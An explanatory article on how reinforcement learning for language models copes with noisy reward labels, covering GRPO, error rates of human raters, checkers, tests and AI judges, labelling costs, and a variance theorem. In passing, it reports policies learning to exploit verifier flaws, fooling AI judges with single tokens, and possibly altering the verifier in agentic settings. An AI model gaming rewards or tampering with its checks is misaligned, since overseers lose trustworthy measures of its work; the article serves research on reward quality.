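# Learning from noisy reward signals in reinforcement learning, and what reward labels are worth paying for

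## How does a model learn from rewards, and where does the noise come in?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it with a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use RL late in development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Some of this training shapes tone and helpfulness, which have no answer key, and the rest improves performance on mathematics and programming problems, which often have one.

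The people and programs that give rewards make mistakes, which researchers call noise. Some of these mistakes cancel out over enough training examples, while others teach the model something false. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters more than their rate. Carefully assigned rewards usually cost more, so anyone training a model has to decide which rewards are worth paying for.

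### One prompt, one training step

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is a rule that gives every possible output a probability. They write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The policy generates text with some randomness, so four attempts at this prompt can differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout and receives a reward label, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

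The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the reward of every possible output weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since the number of possible outputs is astronomical. Nor can anyone differentiate the reward itself: an annotator's opinion has no derivative, and neither does a unit test. A standard identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, gets round both problems:

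$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs that the policy itself produces, so a handful of rollouts can estimate it. With $K$ rollouts the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

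This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimator, which dates from 1992. For each rollout, it finds the direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more probable, then multiplies that direction by how good the rollout was. It averages the results, and training moves the parameters a small step in the averaged direction. A positive multiplier makes a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

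The formula uses the reward only as a multiplier, so almost anything can supply it, and a wrong label changes the parameters as strongly as a right one.

The term $b$ is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. Subtracting it makes the estimate vary less, and the estimate stays correct on average as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout being scored. The difference $r_k - b$, called the advantage, measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline. In the arithmetic example, a baseline of one half turns labels of 1 and 0 into advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, so wrong answers lose probability instead of contributing nothing.

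Much current work on reasoning models takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same prompt. The method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

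that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Every token of a rollout, meaning every word or piece of a word, gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far the update can push the probability of any output, a device known as clipping. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the group mean and drops the division.

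### Four answers and one wrong label

Suppose the four rollouts end in "408", "398", "418" and "408." with a full stop. The first and last are right. With correct labels, the group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows what happens when one label is wrong.

| Labels | "408" | "398" | "418" | "408." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
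| All correct: 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| "398" wrongly accepted: 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| "408." wrongly rejected: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

In the second row, the wrong answer 398 is pushed up instead of down. The other three advantages also change, although their labels are correct, because all four share one mean and one standard deviation. The two right answers lose about two fifths of their reinforcement, and the other wrong answer, 418, is pushed down nearly twice as hard. The third row shows the reverse pattern. A right answer with a stray full stop is pushed down along with the wrong ones, while the remaining right answer gets a larger boost than before.

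The exact figures depend on convention. Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which turns the ±1 of the first row into ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimisation losses, lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. Without any division, as in Dr. GRPO, the second row is +0.25, +0.25, −0.75, +0.25, and every entry still changes between the first row and the second.

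Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that flipping all four labels at once, to 0, 1, 1, 0, changes the sign of every advantage. If all four labels agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt's rewards. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small open model on mathematics problems, and all eight labels were the same in about two thirds of them.

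A single labeling error can also have a large effect in such uniform groups. If all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, correct labels give no update. But if the checker accepts one of them by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. For a group of $G$ answers, the maximum is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.6 for a group of eight. False acceptances are therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

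### Where the labels come from

The older source is human preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Annotators look at pairs of answers and say which is better, and their choices train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. In the usual formulation the probability that people prefer answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is

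$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its training makes the score differences fit the annotators' choices. During RL the reward model scores every rollout in the annotators' place.

RLHF usually adds a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A frozen copy of the starting model computes its own probabilities for each rollout, and the algorithm subtracts more from the reward the further the policy's probabilities move from the copy's. This keeps the policy's text similar to what the starting model would write. Lambert notes that many training set-ups for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

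Errors can enter this pipeline at more than one point. Annotators misread answers, disagree with one another, and contradict their own earlier choices. The reward model learns from those choices and adds approximation errors of its own. It may also be less reliable on text unlike its training examples, and the policy may start to produce such text as it changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these as sources of reward noise, along with deliberate manipulation. A mistaken comparison affects the policy indirectly, by slightly changing the reward model, which then scores thousands of rollouts.

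In math and coding, a program can often do the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the generated code against tests. The verifier is whatever decides during training whether a rollout counts as correct. It makes a false positive when it rewards an incorrect rollout and a false negative when it fails to reward a correct one.

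A "verifiable" reward can still be wrong, because the answer key may be wrong or incomplete, or the checker may compare answers badly. For example, a checker that matches strings will treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four mathematics checkers, found expressions that passed on their own but failed when followed by a full stop. It also found that one checker wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

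Tests for code have a different weakness, because they cover only the inputs someone thought of. For example, a sorting program that returns its input unchanged will pass if every test list is already in order. More generally, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that a failed check can be firm evidence that an answer is wrong, while a passed check means only that nothing has yet shown it to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi add that noise can enter when the policy works in a computer environment with access to files, because the policy may be able to alter the verifier itself.

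The third source of labels is another language model, called an AI judge or LLM-as-a-judge. It receives the prompt, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Judges can work where no answer key exists, such as on essays or legal questions, often with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Developers also use them to replace the annotators in RLHF, so the three sources mix in practice.

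A judge can make mistakes about substance, as a human grader can, but it can also respond to features unrelated to quality. El Mansouri and colleagues describe judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. A faulty rubric is a separate source of error, and it would mislead the policy even if the judge applied it perfectly.

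### Kinds of error

Random error is error that favours no particular kind of output. For right-or-wrong labels, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as error whose probability depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, not on the prompt or the answer's wording. For example, an annotator might hit the wrong key one time in ten. Over many labels, a right answer would then receive an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still score higher, and more data makes the difference clearer. On a graded scale, random error can average out to zero, as when a rater is a point too generous as often as a point too harsh.

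Systematic error depends on what the output looks like. A verifier that accepts anything containing a certain keyword makes systematic false positives, and one that rejects a certain answer format makes systematic false negatives. Averaging does not remove these errors, because the verifier misjudges the same outputs in the same way every time. Egashira and colleagues point out that the verifier's error rates stay fixed throughout training when errors are random, but can change when they are systematic, since the policy may learn to produce the keyword or to avoid the format. If it learns to produce the keyword, a verifier that at first errs on 1% of outputs could later err on most of them.

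Errors also differ in whether they repeat. Resampled error is drawn anew each time the verifier scores an answer. For example, an AI judge that generates text with some randomness may pass an answer once and fail the same answer later. Persistent error recurs whenever the same prompt does, as when a misprint in the answer key penalises the right answer every time. In their experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at each encounter with a prompt, and they note that this design does not model a verifier's persistent errors.

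The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A judge's verdicts may contain random error that is resampled on each run, along with a systematic preference for confident prose. Misprints scattered through an answer key are persistent, but they need not reward any general style of answer. Extra rollouts on a prompt with a misprinted answer will not help, though a large supply of correctly keyed prompts may outweigh the misprint. A reward model's errors are also persistent, even if the annotators' mistakes were random, because the trained network is a fixed function and will repeat any error it makes on a given piece of text.

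### Why cost belongs in the same question

Developers can often pay for more accurate reward labels by asking several annotators instead of one, hiring specialists, writing more tests or running a larger judge model. Egashira and colleagues observe that the strongest language models may be too expensive to use as verifiers, which makes smaller models and simple code analysers attractive even though they may make systematic errors.

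*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training policies inside a learned simulation of the world, gives the simplest form of the trade-off between spending per label and number of rollouts. With a labelling budget $B$ and a cost $c$ per rollout, the number of rollouts is $K = B/c$, so doubling the spending on each label halves the number of rollouts the policy can learn from.

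Suppose a judgement costs one dollar, the budget is $900, and each annotator is independently wrong 20% of the time. The budget covers one judgement on each of 900 rollouts, or three judgements on each of 300 rollouts, combined by majority vote. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4% but leaves a third as many labelled rollouts. The better choice depends on how label error and the number of rollouts each affect the policy gradient.

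The benefit of a majority vote also depends on the annotators making their errors independently. If all three overrate confident prose, the majority vote will too, and the second and third opinions won't correct that error.

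## How often are real reward labels wrong, and what do they cost?

That example assumed annotators were wrong 20% of the time to keep the arithmetic easy. Real error rates are hard to measure because each label has to be compared with a right answer, and a question like "which of these two replies is more helpful?" may not have one. For preferences, researchers mostly report how often two people agree. For mathematics and code, they can regrade the outputs more carefully or run more tests, although the new grades are sometimes wrong too.

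### Human preferences

In 2022 Anthropic reported that raters agreed on 63% of the comparisons in its helpfulness data, where random choices would agree on 50%. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives 60 to 70% as the range that OpenAI and Anthropic found among crowdworkers.

Newer figures vary with the task. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team judged the same 50 pairs of outputs for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summarisation pairs, with margins of error of about 11 and 14 points respectively.

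Raw agreement looks better than it is, because some of it is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Banerjee's two raters had a kappa of 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.21 on summarisation, so their agreement on summaries was only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. If chance agreement is one half, Anthropic's 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

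We can estimate accuracy from agreement if we assume that every comparison has a right answer and that each of two raters finds it with probability $a$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 80% then implies that each rater is wrong about 11% of the time, 63% implies 24%, and 60% implies 28%. Both assumptions can fail. Raters who share a bias toward long replies will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and raters who want different things from a reply can disagree without either being wrong.

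Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the pairs, the reply that the annotator had rejected had the higher average score, even though the models were trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

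The researchers then relabelled a separate validation set with GPT-4. It agreed with the annotators on only 16% of the pairs where the reward models contradicted the annotators most strongly, 54% of those where the reward models scored the two replies about equally, and 96% of those where they supported the annotators most strongly. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but the pattern suggests that bad labels are concentrated in particular pairs and that in many of the others neither reply is clearly better.

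### Checkers for mathematics

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four training sets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right (precision), but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers (recall), a false negative rate of 14%. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest set and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the models giving the answers became stronger, so a checker that works well at the start of a project may reject more right answers later.

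How often a correct answer is marked wrong depends heavily on the checking software. Xin took 4,990 correct answers, rewrote them without changing the mathematics, and ran the rewrites through the four checkers in the audit. The best checker accepted 95.2% of them and the worst 53.8%. Those two were different programs, but two settings of a single program also disagreed on half the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under that program's default setting. Models do not produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these percentages are not error rates in training, but they do show that much of the error is easy to fix.

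*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger number. Two AI judges agreed that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one common checker were right, and the researchers confirmed all but one of the 200 of these they inspected by hand. This is a share of rejections, which is easy to confuse with the false negative rate, the share of right answers that are rejected. For example, if a policy gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the checker wrongly rejects 14% of right answers, it rejects 112 right answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

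The same researchers also tracked the checker during training on difficult problems, where it wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. At one early point, it marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the AI judges found no correct answer for only 35%. The policy learns nothing from a group whose labels are all the same, so on about 15% of prompts the checker's errors left it unable to learn from correct answers it had produced.

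The error may instead be in the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, are wrong. They also report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong. In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors.

### Tests for code

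Test suites for small exercises tend to err in the other direction, by passing wrong programs. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems that researchers often use for training, has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model with the original tests as its reward and collected all 2,821 programs that passed those tests but failed the extended ones. On inspection, 48% were definitely wrong. For two other models, the shares were 45% and 63%. The stricter suite has faults of its own, so counting every program that fails it as a false positive can overstate the number of false positives by about a factor of two.

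Both kinds of error are common in larger software projects. SWE-Gym is a collection of real bug reports used to train coding agents, models that edit a whole code repository. The agent reads the report and submits a patch, and the reward depends on whether the patch passes hidden tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine the tests one condition at a time. The team counted a false negative only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the bug report.

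By that standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects some correct fixes. A test might require an exact error message, or call a function that the bug report never names. The share of correct patches rejected could be much lower, since a faulty test may still pass many of them. In one training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. When the team added the missing requirement to one bug report, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero.

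To estimate false positives, the team examined 1,854 distinct patches that passed. At least 26% were wrong, meaning that both AI models labelled them incorrect and a test run showed that they broke something. Another 37% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives without seeing the verdicts. One confirmed 10 and the other 12, so even the cautious 26% figure may be somewhat high.

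*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found lower error rates in patches that had already been used as training data. Of 873 patches from one public set, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and called 6.9% of the patches wrong. In a second set, 5.4% were wrong by the same measure. These rates are probably below 26% largely because the studies counted different patches. Rajan sampled one successful attempt per task from released training data, while the SWE-Gym team collected every distinct passing patch from eight attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model.

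Adding tests catches more wrong programs but can also reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The project had already revised or removed new tests on 53 tasks because they checked for details specific to the reference solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, on a single problem, added tests cut the false positive rate from 20% to 3% but also cut the acceptance of correct solutions from 100% to 81%.

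### AI judges

Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly tests its consistency. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on each question matched its majority verdict. About a third of the questions produced no variation, while more than a quarter had over 20% of verdicts in the minority. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of questions, a kappa of 0.51. The study used only 29 questions, older models, and replies of deliberately similar quality, so it probably overstates how inconsistent a current judge would be on easier comparisons.

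Banerjee and colleagues found somewhat higher self-consistency in the open model that labelled their training data, at 92% for helpfulness and 88% for summarisation. A different judge agreed with their two human raters on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness pairs, and on 78% and 66% of the summarisation pairs, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

Agreement among AI judges doesn't show that their scores are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI judges scored analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges reached 0.41 among themselves when scoring comprehensiveness, while the people reached only 0.09. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Because the people barely agreed, their average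 is an unreliable standard, which would lower the correlation however accurate the AI judges were.

Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, to recover a judge's 50-vote verdict with 95% probability, but that verdict still includes the judge's biases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine different leading models, used together as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

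Judges do much better when they can see the right answer. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade mathematics with the answer key, its verdicts matched human ones with a kappa of 0.93. Gupta and Joshi report that another AI verifier did worse on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

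The example of judges approving a single colon comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often judges accept a response that is only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models all date from 2024, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples of such responses to a judge's training data greatly reduced the problem. The responses were chosen to fool the judge, so these rates matter for training only if the policy starts to produce similar text.

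A judge's error rate also depends on which model it is grading and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible. The same verifier rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Because the model changes during training, an error rate measured only beforehand may no longer hold by the end.

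### Prices

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30. They derived this from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies from a language model. Dividing that total by the roughly 45,000 examples in the released data gives $1.33, and dividing it by the 39,000 in the project's paper gives $1.54. The estimate is good enough to show the order of magnitude, but it comes from a different task at 2022 wages and covers only the workers' pay.

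Their synthetic pairs cost 1.0 cent each for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation, at the prices a commercial provider charged for running open models in July 2026. These prices include writing the prompt and both replies, but almost all of the money went on judging, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. Judging 105,882 helpfulness pairs cost $1,053, or about 0.03 cents a vote, and a summarisation vote cost about 0.06 cents. A human comparison thus cost 2,000 to 4,000 times as much as a single vote.

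Those votes were on short texts. A reasoning model's rollout may run to 10,000 tokens, and at the same prices, just having a judge read it would cost about 0.3 cents. Judging also takes time. When Huang and colleagues added a small AI judge to recheck answers that their rule-based checker had rejected, training took 25.7% longer. The same proportion would add 16 hours to a run of the size that Plesner and colleagues report, which is about 64 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

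Checking a rollout with a program costs very little. Xin allowed each mathematical check at most five seconds on an ordinary processor. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, that costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Running a repository's tests takes longer, but Rajan's whole audit needed only a few hours of test execution. Finding out whether the tests were right cost more. Rajan paid $46 for AI models to write extra checks for the 873 patches, or about five cents per patch.

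The main expense in fixing reward labels is expert time. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks, and fixed or discarded 480 of them. That averages 33 minutes per task across the full set, or $55 at an illustrative $100 an hour. Experts also miss errors. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests when OpenAI re-examined 138 of its harder tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

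However, a repaired test suite can score any number of rollouts. The SWE-Gym team's training runs used 20 rollouts per task, so a $55 repair would add $2.75 per rollout in one run, and less if more runs reused the task. Grading by hand doesn't allow this saving, because a doctor or lawyer has to read each new answer.

The table brings the errors and prices together. Except in the crowdworker row, the dollar figures are calculations from the totals and assumptions above.

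| Source of label | Measured error | Usual direction | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person comparing two replies | 60–80% agreement between raters; 11–28% wrong if errors are independent | Either way; agreement does not reveal shared biases | About $1.30 |
| Rule-based mathematics checker | Rejects 14% of right answers on average, 22% on a harder set | False negatives | Under 0.01 cents |
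| Hidden tests for repository tasks | 5–7% of patches wrong in two training sets, at least 26% of distinct passing patches in another; 55% of tasks have a test that rejects correct fixes | Both | Processor time; about 5 cents to audit a patch |
| AI judge without an answer key | 66–78% agreement with people | Varies by judge; can favour the reply shown first | 0.03–0.06 cents a vote on short texts |
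| AI judge with an answer key | From near-human (kappa 0.93) to 34% false positives and 16% false negatives | Often false positives | About 0.3 cents for a 10,000-token rollout |
| Engineers checking a task's tests | Screening missed unfair tests in at least 59% of 138 hard tasks | Missed false negatives | About 33 minutes per task, spread over all its rollouts |

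## What does random reward error do to the policy gradient?

Random errors in reward labels leave the average policy-gradient estimate unchanged but make individual estimates vary more. The policy then needs more rollouts to learn as reliably as it would from exact labels. Timor and colleagues proved this for REINFORCE and bounded the increase in variance. The result does not hold exactly for GRPO, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation computed from the same noisy labels.

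### The theorem

The theorem covers tasks with several steps, such as issuing a series of commands and receiving a reward after each one. At step $t$ the policy is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less. The label at step $t$ is $r_t + \eta_t$, where the errors $\eta_t$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and are independent of one another and of what the policy does.

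With several steps, REINFORCE multiplies each action's log-probability gradient, $w_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, by the discounted sum of the labels from that step on. Adding these products over the steps and averaging over $K$ rollouts gives the estimate $\hat g$. Let $W^2$ be the largest squared length of $w_t$ within a rollout, averaged over rollouts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{exact}}], \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\hat g] \le \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{exact}}] + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2\, H\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

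where $\hat g_{\text{exact}}$ is the same estimate with error-free labels, and the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its components.

Doubling the number of rollouts halves the extra variance. Halving the typical size of the errors cuts it to a quarter, because the formula contains their variance. For long tasks the limit can be very loose, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 with a discount of 0.99.

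When a language model's whole answer gets a single label, the answer counts as one action. Then $H = 1$, discounting has no effect, and the extra variance is exactly $\sigma_\eta^2 W^2 / K$.

### The proof

1. **Separate the error.** The estimate is a weighted sum of labels, so a single-rollout estimate equals the exact-label estimate plus a term $\delta$ that contains only the errors. This step assumes that the error adds to the reward.
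2. **Average the error.** Hold the rollout fixed, so that every $w_t$ is a constant. Each error in $\delta$ averages zero, so $\delta$ does too, and the expected estimate stays the same. This step uses the zero mean and the independence of the errors from the rollout.
3. **Find the variance of $\delta$.** The error at step $t'$ affects the credit for every action up to that step, so its total weight is $v_{t'} = \sum_{t \le t'} \gamma^{t'-t} w_t$. The variance of $\delta$ is $\sigma_\eta^2 \sum_{t'} \|v_{t'}\|^2$. There are no cross terms because the errors at different steps are independent.
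4. **Limit the weights.** Each $v_{t'}$ is at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ times as long as the longest $w_t$. Adding up $H$ squared weights and averaging over rollouts gives at most $\sigma_\eta^2 H W^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. This step needs a discount below 1 and a finite $W^2$.
5. **Add the two variances.** Since $\delta$ averages zero for every fixed rollout, it is uncorrelated with the exact-label estimate, and the variances simply add.
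6. **Average over rollouts.** The mean of $K$ independent estimates has $1/K$ of the variance of one. This step assumes that errors on different rollouts are independent, which fails if a judge misreads a prompt and grades every answer to it by the wrong standard.

The published statement assumes slightly less than the proof uses. It assumes only that each error is independent of the states and actions so far, while steps 2 and 5 of the proof hold the entire rollout fixed, including later states and actions. If an agent sees a mistaken reward partway through and acts differently afterward, the result for the expected value still holds, but the error can become correlated with later rewards, and the variance bound may fail.

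Timor and colleagues also equate the expected estimate with the gradient of the discounted reward. Strictly, the two are equal only if the estimator includes an extra factor of $\gamma^t$ at each step, which theirs omits. Adding it doesn't change the conclusions about label error. Neither point affects an answer that gets one label at the end.

### Two actions

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B, and one parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of A through the logistic function. When the two actions are equally likely, the log-probability gradient is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The correct reward is 1 for A and 0 for B.

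With exact labels, a rollout that chooses A gives an estimate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and one that chooses B gives −0.5 × 0 = 0. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient. Each estimate differs from it by 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625.

If the labels also have random error with a variance of 1, they are typically off by about as much as the two rewards differ. The error is multiplied by +0.5 or −0.5 in the estimate, which adds 0.25 to the variance and doesn't change the average. The total variance is 0.3125, five times the original, so the same precision takes five times as many rollouts.

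### Why a baseline does not help with label error

Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward changes the exact-label estimates to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for B. Both now equal the true gradient, so the baseline has removed all the variance from sampling. The label error is still multiplied by 0.5 or −0.5, so it still adds 0.25 to the variance.

| Labels and baseline | Variance from sampling | Variance from label error | Rollouts for a standard error of 10% of the gradient |
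|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no baseline | 0.0625 | 0 | 100 |
| Noisy, no baseline | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 500 |
| Exact, baseline 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy, baseline 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |

In general, the average squared size of a one-rollout estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|w\|^2 (r-b)^2\big] + \sigma_\eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|w\|^2\big]$$

and the baseline $b$ appears only in the first term. A baseline works by cancelling what is predictable about the reward. Random label error is unpredictable, so no baseline chosen in advance can cancel it. Only more rollouts or more accurate labels reduce its effect, and which of them is the better purchase depends on their prices.

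In practice, the baseline is often computed from noisy labels too. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which includes the label of the rollout being scored, so part of the signal cancels along with part of the error. Relative to the remaining signal, label error in a group of $G$ rollouts has the same variance as it would with $G-1$ rollouts and an independent baseline, so a group of eight loses the equivalent of one rollout.

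With right-or-wrong labels, the error depends on the true reward $r$, because a 1 can only be mislabeled as 0 and a 0 only as 1. If 10% of labels flip in each direction, every label equals $0.1 + 0.8r$ plus a remainder that averages zero and has a variance of 0.09. In the two-action example, the average gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the remainder adds a variance of 0.0225. With the baseline, 57 rollouts then give a standard error of 10% of the average gradient. Systematic errors, by contrast, change the direction of the average update.

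### Signal and noise over the course of training

A given variance matters more when the gradient is small. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, divide the variance of the estimate by the squared length of the true gradient to get a noise-to-signal ratio. At a ratio of 4, the noise in a single rollout is typically twice as large as the gradient. Other papers use a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gradient to the noise instead.

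In the two-action example, let $p$ be the probability of choosing A. The true gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$ and approaches zero as the policy settles on either action. Label error adds $\sigma_\eta^2\, p(1-p)$ to the variance of the gradient estimate. Dividing this by the squared gradient gives a noise-to-signal ratio of $\sigma_\eta^2 / \big(p(1-p)\big)$. The table uses an error variance of 1 and no baseline.

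| Probability of A | True gradient | Ratio from sampling | Ratio from label error | Rollouts needed, relative to exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 | 101 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 11 | 101 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 101 | 10,001 times |

When the policy rarely chooses A, learning is slow even with exact labels, and label error only doubles the number of rollouts needed. Once the policy chooses A 99% of the time, exact labels would give a very precise gradient estimate, so almost all of the noise comes from label error. The same labels can therefore be adequate early in training but much too noisy for gaining the last few points of accuracy.

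When success is rare, most rollouts contain no information about what works. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that for REINFORCE with right-or-wrong rewards and no baseline, the average gradient estimate in any direction, divided by its root-mean-square size, is at most the square root of the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, this signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.1, so it takes on the order of 100 rollouts just to tell whether to increase or decrease a parameter.

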